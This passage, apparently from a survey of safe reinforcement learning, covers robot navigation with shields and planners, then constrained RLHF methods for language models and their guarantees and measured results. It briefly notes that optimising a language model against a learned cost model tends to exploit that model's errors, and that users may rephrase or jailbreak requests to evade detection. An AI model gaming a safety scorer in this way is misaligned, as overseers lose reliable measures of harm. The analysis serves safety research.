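The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63% and lowered returns on all three tasks. Thousands of violations remained because the shield starts with a poor model and a poor backup policy.

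### A penalty followed by a planner

Some designers train a policy with a constant penalty and then use a model to correct its actions. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) trains an actor and a critic in simulation with a penalty of 1,000 or 1,500 for each step that violates a constraint. During operation, a planner starts from the actor's proposal, simulates variations with a model of the robot's dynamics, and looks for a short plan with a low risk of collision. The robot follows the plan briefly before replanning.

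The guarantee has two levels of probability, as in the chance-constrained methods:

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{safe for the next }N\text{ steps})\ge1-\beta\big)\ge1-\delta$$

For a small aeroplane with a depth camera, a plan covers about 1.1 seconds, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The guarantee does not cover a whole flight. If a flight consisted of ten 1.1-second stretches, each with the full 10% risk, the chance of at least one collision would be 65%.

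Polevoy and colleagues also study when training with a penalty leaves a safe action within the planner's reach. They first show that if some policy never violates the constraint and has an expected cost of $V$ in time and effort, the optimal policy under penalty $\kappa$ has an expected discounted violation of at most $V/\kappa$. With $V=50$ and $\kappa=1{,}000$, this bound is 0.05, so the optimal policy may still violate the constraint slightly. Under further assumptions, they prove that if the penalty is large enough, some action close to the optimal policy's choice satisfies the constraint and still makes progress towards the goal.

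The proof assumes that the value function is continuous, which is doubtful at the edge of an obstacle, where a penalty of 1,000 switches on. It also assumes that the region around the optimal action stays the same size as the penalty grows, but that region depends on the value function, which includes the penalty. Finally, the proof applies to the optimal value function, while the planner uses a learned one. Polevoy and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two is unknown in practice.

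To test the idea, they trained 13 actor-critics with increasing penalties for a simulated car whose goal lay among dense obstacles. With the planner, the car could reach the goal at smaller penalties than the actor needed on its own. The planner also raised the share of successful trials in the main experiments:

| Test | Trials | Actor alone | Actor with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rally car, simulated clutter | 100 | 90% | 97% |
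| Model rally car, hardware | 20 | 85% | 95% |
| Aeroplane, simulation | 100 | 81% | 90% |
| Aeroplane, simulation with an unfamiliar horizontal bar | 100 | 46% | 76% |
| Aeroplane, hardware | 10 | 40% | 80% |

The rally car never violated a constraint with the planner, and its few failures came from getting stuck. Zero violations in 20 hardware trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14%. In another hardware test, the actor and critic had learned with the wrong distance between the car's wheels. The car violated constraints in 30% of trials with the actor alone. With the planner it violated none, though it got stuck in 20% of trials. The planner's model had the correct distance, so it could compensate for mistakes in the learned policy.

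The aeroplane failed more often, even with the planner. It has more complex dynamics and a narrow field of view, and the collision constraint covers only obstacles the camera has recently seen.

### Model or probability?

A learner with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee that it will avoid every failure while it explores. Accepting a small probability of failure does not remove the need for prior knowledge. The robot at the door needs some to keep its lifetime risk below 1%, just as it does to keep that risk at zero. This knowledge does not have to be a model. The common view that penalties and safety critics either need a model or satisfy their constraints only with some probability is therefore only roughly right about safety during learning.

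Having a model does not make a guarantee certain either. LAMBDA, the learned shield and the planner all depend on a sufficiently accurate model, and the guarantees for the last two are probabilistic. Even with an exact model, failure remains possible if a gust of wind can blow the robot off the shelf from any position.

Under the conditions of *Safe Value Functions*, a large enough constant penalty makes every optimal policy safe with certainty, even if the agent trains without a model. But the designer needs some knowledge of the dynamics to choose a large enough penalty, and the agent may never reach an optimal policy.

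Even if training produces a safe policy, someone has to verify that it is safe. In a small deterministic world, an engineer can run the policy from every starting state and see whether it ever fails. For a robot with continuous position and speed, the engineer can test only a sample of the starting states. To be certain about the rest, the engineer needs a model, or at least a limit on how much the outcome can differ between nearby starting states.

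## Do these methods carry over to training language models?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end of the text. The reward measures how helpful the finished response is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. In an actor-critic version, such as the one in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the language model is the actor, and two critics estimate the reward and cost to come from a partly written response.

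A simulator can detect that a robot is standing on a patch, but no sensor can detect that a response is harmful, so somebody has to judge it. Training produces far more responses than people can read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements, from people or from another AI system, and train a cost model to predict them, which means the cost that the agent has to limit is an estimate.

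### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences, then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost limit, using a three-step method.

1. Annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
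2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. PPO trains the language model on both scores, with the usual adjustable multiplier on the average cost.

Annotators who rank helpfulness and safety separately don't have to weigh one against the other. For example, a detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

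The cost model $C$ turns rankings into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ is more harmful than }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. If their scores differ by 2, the formula gives a probability of 88%. The formula depends only on this difference, so rankings alone do not determine which score separates safe responses from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix this boundary at zero.

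The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for new prompts that elicited harmful responses. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning 89% of comparisons with the original.

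Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two smallest improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three largest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still preferred those from the model trained with the adjustable multiplier. A weight between the ones they tried might have done better. The fall from 53% to 2% doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect either, because the later rounds also had new prompts and new annotations.

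### Does the weight have to change during training?

RLHF usually subtracts a second penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, to stop the language model from drifting into unnatural text. This term removes the ties that made a fixed weight fail in the two-state example. *LARA*, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), uses the fact that each multiplier then has a single best policy:

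$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time. The detailed one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\beta=1$ and a limit of zero on the average cost, the results are:

| Weight on cost | Probability of the detailed response | Average cost |
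|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 1.58 |
| 0.525 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | −0.81 |

The cost now falls smoothly as the weight rises, and a constant weight of 0.525 gives the constrained optimum. The designer still has to find this weight, but LARA reduces the problem to that one-dimensional search and leaves the language model unchanged. The result assumes the policy can match any distribution over responses, which a retrained network can only approximate.

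Other researchers have improved the multiplier method or replaced its reinforcement learning loop. An adjustable multiplier may satisfy the limit only on average over training, so *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the last policy. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the constrained approach to models that handle images as well as text. *BSO* (2026) describes two methods, SACPO and SafeDPO, that train directly on preference pairs. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. SafeDPO makes one pass over the data, after swapping the two responses in any pair where annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

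### When safe responses offset harmful ones

In the two-response example, the policy meets its limit exactly and still gives the harmful response a quarter of the time. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. In one of their experiments, the average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of the responses were unsafe, and training with the average constraint did not make the model any safer.

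Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a property of all possible responses. Peng and colleagues return to the stricter aim and penalise $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max\{0,C(x,y)\}]$, so a very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. The two prompts above then have an average penalised cost of 2.5 instead of −2.5. In the experiment, this penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. However, a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so if any harmful response exists, the model can approach the strict requirement but never meet it.

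Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a constant penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, penalizes only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, as P3O does. According to their theorem, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and the penalty factor is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. That minimum should be doubled, because the average rewards of two policies can differ by $2R_{\max}$. In practice, they choose a moderate factor by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$. The "certified" limit still applies to the average cost over prompts.

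Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. They found CS-RLHF's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. They also found CS-RLHF's response more helpful in 602 cases and Safe RLHF's in 503. But CS-RLHF has a new cost model as well as a new penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much the penalty contributed.

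Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and the reference model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps at ranks where the new model's cost is lower and ignores the ranks where it is higher. The total must reach a set value, 10 in the experiments. If the reference model always has a cost of 0, a new model with a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and 50 in the rest passes with a total of 10.8, despite its much worse tail. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the ranks where the new model has a higher cost to disappear. A version that counts only the highest costs, as CVaR does, reduces this problem.

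With a 3-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version that weights all ranks equally. The cost model used in training also judged which responses were safe. GPT-4o-mini, an independent judge, compared responses to new adversarial prompts and preferred the CVaR version in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF in 25%, and the rest were ties. This difference is smaller than the spread between training runs.

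### Errors in the cost model

Dai and colleagues tested the cost models from their three rounds on held-out data. The models identified the more harmful of two responses in 74% to 76% of pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or harmful. A model trained on data from all three rounds scored 70% and 86%, respectively. Some of the ranking errors reflect disagreement among the annotators.

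Pandit and colleagues found far larger errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. It marked only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF language model as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 safe. One response it scored as unsafe told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. They also blame the rankings, because five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore push a safe response's cost above zero merely because other responses are safer.

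These results are hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. The cost model may do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, or the two teams may have applied different cut-offs. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model marked 786 of the same responses as safe, and the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. Such errors can spread to later work. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures harm with the Safe RLHF team's cost model.

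Training a language model to get low scores from a cost model, or searching for responses that do, tends to find the cost model's mistakes, as it does with a safety critic. A lower measured cost can therefore mean that the language model has become safer or that it now produces responses the cost model scores too low.

### Testing a model before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside. It trains on the rest with a deliberately strict limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The program then generates responses to the $m$ reserved prompts and accepts the model only if

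$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le\tau$$

where $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the program reports that it found no solution. With $\delta=0.1$, a standard deviation of 5 and 4,000 responses, the average has to be at least 0.10 below the limit. With 100 responses, it has to be 0.65 below.

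The theorem guarantees that the program returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. This does not mean that 90% of responses are safe. The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of $\tau$, so if the limit is −12, it would accept a model with an average cost of −5.

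A more serious problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged, so an average below zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. The guarantee is therefore only as meaningful as the limit the designer chooses on that scale.

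In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that $\delta$ allows. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test catches unsafe models. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

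### Searching for a safe response

Ji and colleagues aim for an almost-sure constraint without retraining the language model. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a cost budget and uses the state tracking and infinite penalty of *Saute RL*. According to their theorem, the best policy for this modified problem stays within the budget with probability one if its expected cost is finite.

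This aim is more realistic for text than for a robot in the wind, because nothing can change a token after the program chooses it. If a prompt has at least one safe response, such as a refusal, the program can always give that one. But the theorem assumes that the program finds the best policy and that the cost function is correct. It also requires every cost to be non-negative, since harmless tokens could otherwise replenish the budget.

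In practice, the program samples several continuations at a time, keeps the most promising and repeats. A small critic uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the finished response will stay within budget. This search can miss safe responses. If only 1% of continuations are safe, 100 independent samples will all be unsafe 37% of the time.

With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within the limit, so about one in eleven still broke a constraint that the theorem guarantees will hold almost surely. It reached 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF. Both figures use Dai and colleagues' cost model to measure harm, so a harmful response counts as safe if that model scores it too low. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

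### Floors for several preferences

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, do without reward and cost models during training. Their method, MOPO, learns from pairwise preferences and solves

$$\max_\pi\;p(\pi\succ\mu)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_k(\pi\succ\mu)\ge b_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the new policy's response to one from an older policy $\mu$ on the main objective, such as helpfulness. The same probability for another objective, such as harmlessness, is $q_k$, and $b_k$ is its floor. A floor of 0.6 means people should prefer the new response on that objective at least 60% of the time. Because a limited dataset can make these probabilities look too high, MOPO applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate. The weight $\tau$ now applies to the KL penalty.

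In Agnihotri and colleagues' method, the program periodically resets each floor to a fraction $\beta$ of the level that an earlier policy achieved. The designer does not have to know the right floors or search for them, but the safety requirement is weaker because the floors can fall. With $\beta=0.9$, a floor of 0.6 could fall to about 0.35 after five resets if the policy drops to its floor each time.

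On a synthetic problem with three actions, MOPO found the known best policy. Further tests used language models with up to 8 billion parameters and reward models that scored qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, while PARM, a competing method, scored 0.28 and 0.24. These differences were within the spread between runs. The gap was wider with OpenChat, a larger model, where MOPO scored 0.43 and 0.41 and PARM scored 0.38 and 0.37. When humour was added as a third objective, MOPO had the best helpfulness and humour scores of the multi-objective methods, but its harmlessness score was 0.17, below PARM's 0.23. These scores are averages, so they don't show how often a response was harmful.

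### Known transitions, uncertain costs

For a robot, the cost is often easy to measure, but the effect of an action is uncertain. When a language model writes a single response, the cost is harder to measure, but the text that results from adding a token is known exactly, so a program can look ahead without learning a model of the dynamics. The program can also generate a harmful draft, score it and delete it before anyone reads it, an option the robot at the unopened door did not have.

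This advantage shrinks when people have to read the drafts. Some RLHF methods learn by slightly altering the policy and asking people to compare the results, so annotators see responses from policies that nobody has checked. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to satisfy the harmlessness constraints, and proves that its algorithm does so with high probability. The constraints limit only expected harm, so individual responses can still be harmful.

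The transitions are also known only until the response ends, because the next state then depends on what the user writes, which the program cannot predict exactly. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end. It proves that its multiplier methods converge to the best policy and bounds the number of human comparisons they need. In a conversation, a harmless reply can lead to a harmful one several messages later, so a cost model that scores each response separately may miss the step at which the conversation became dangerous.
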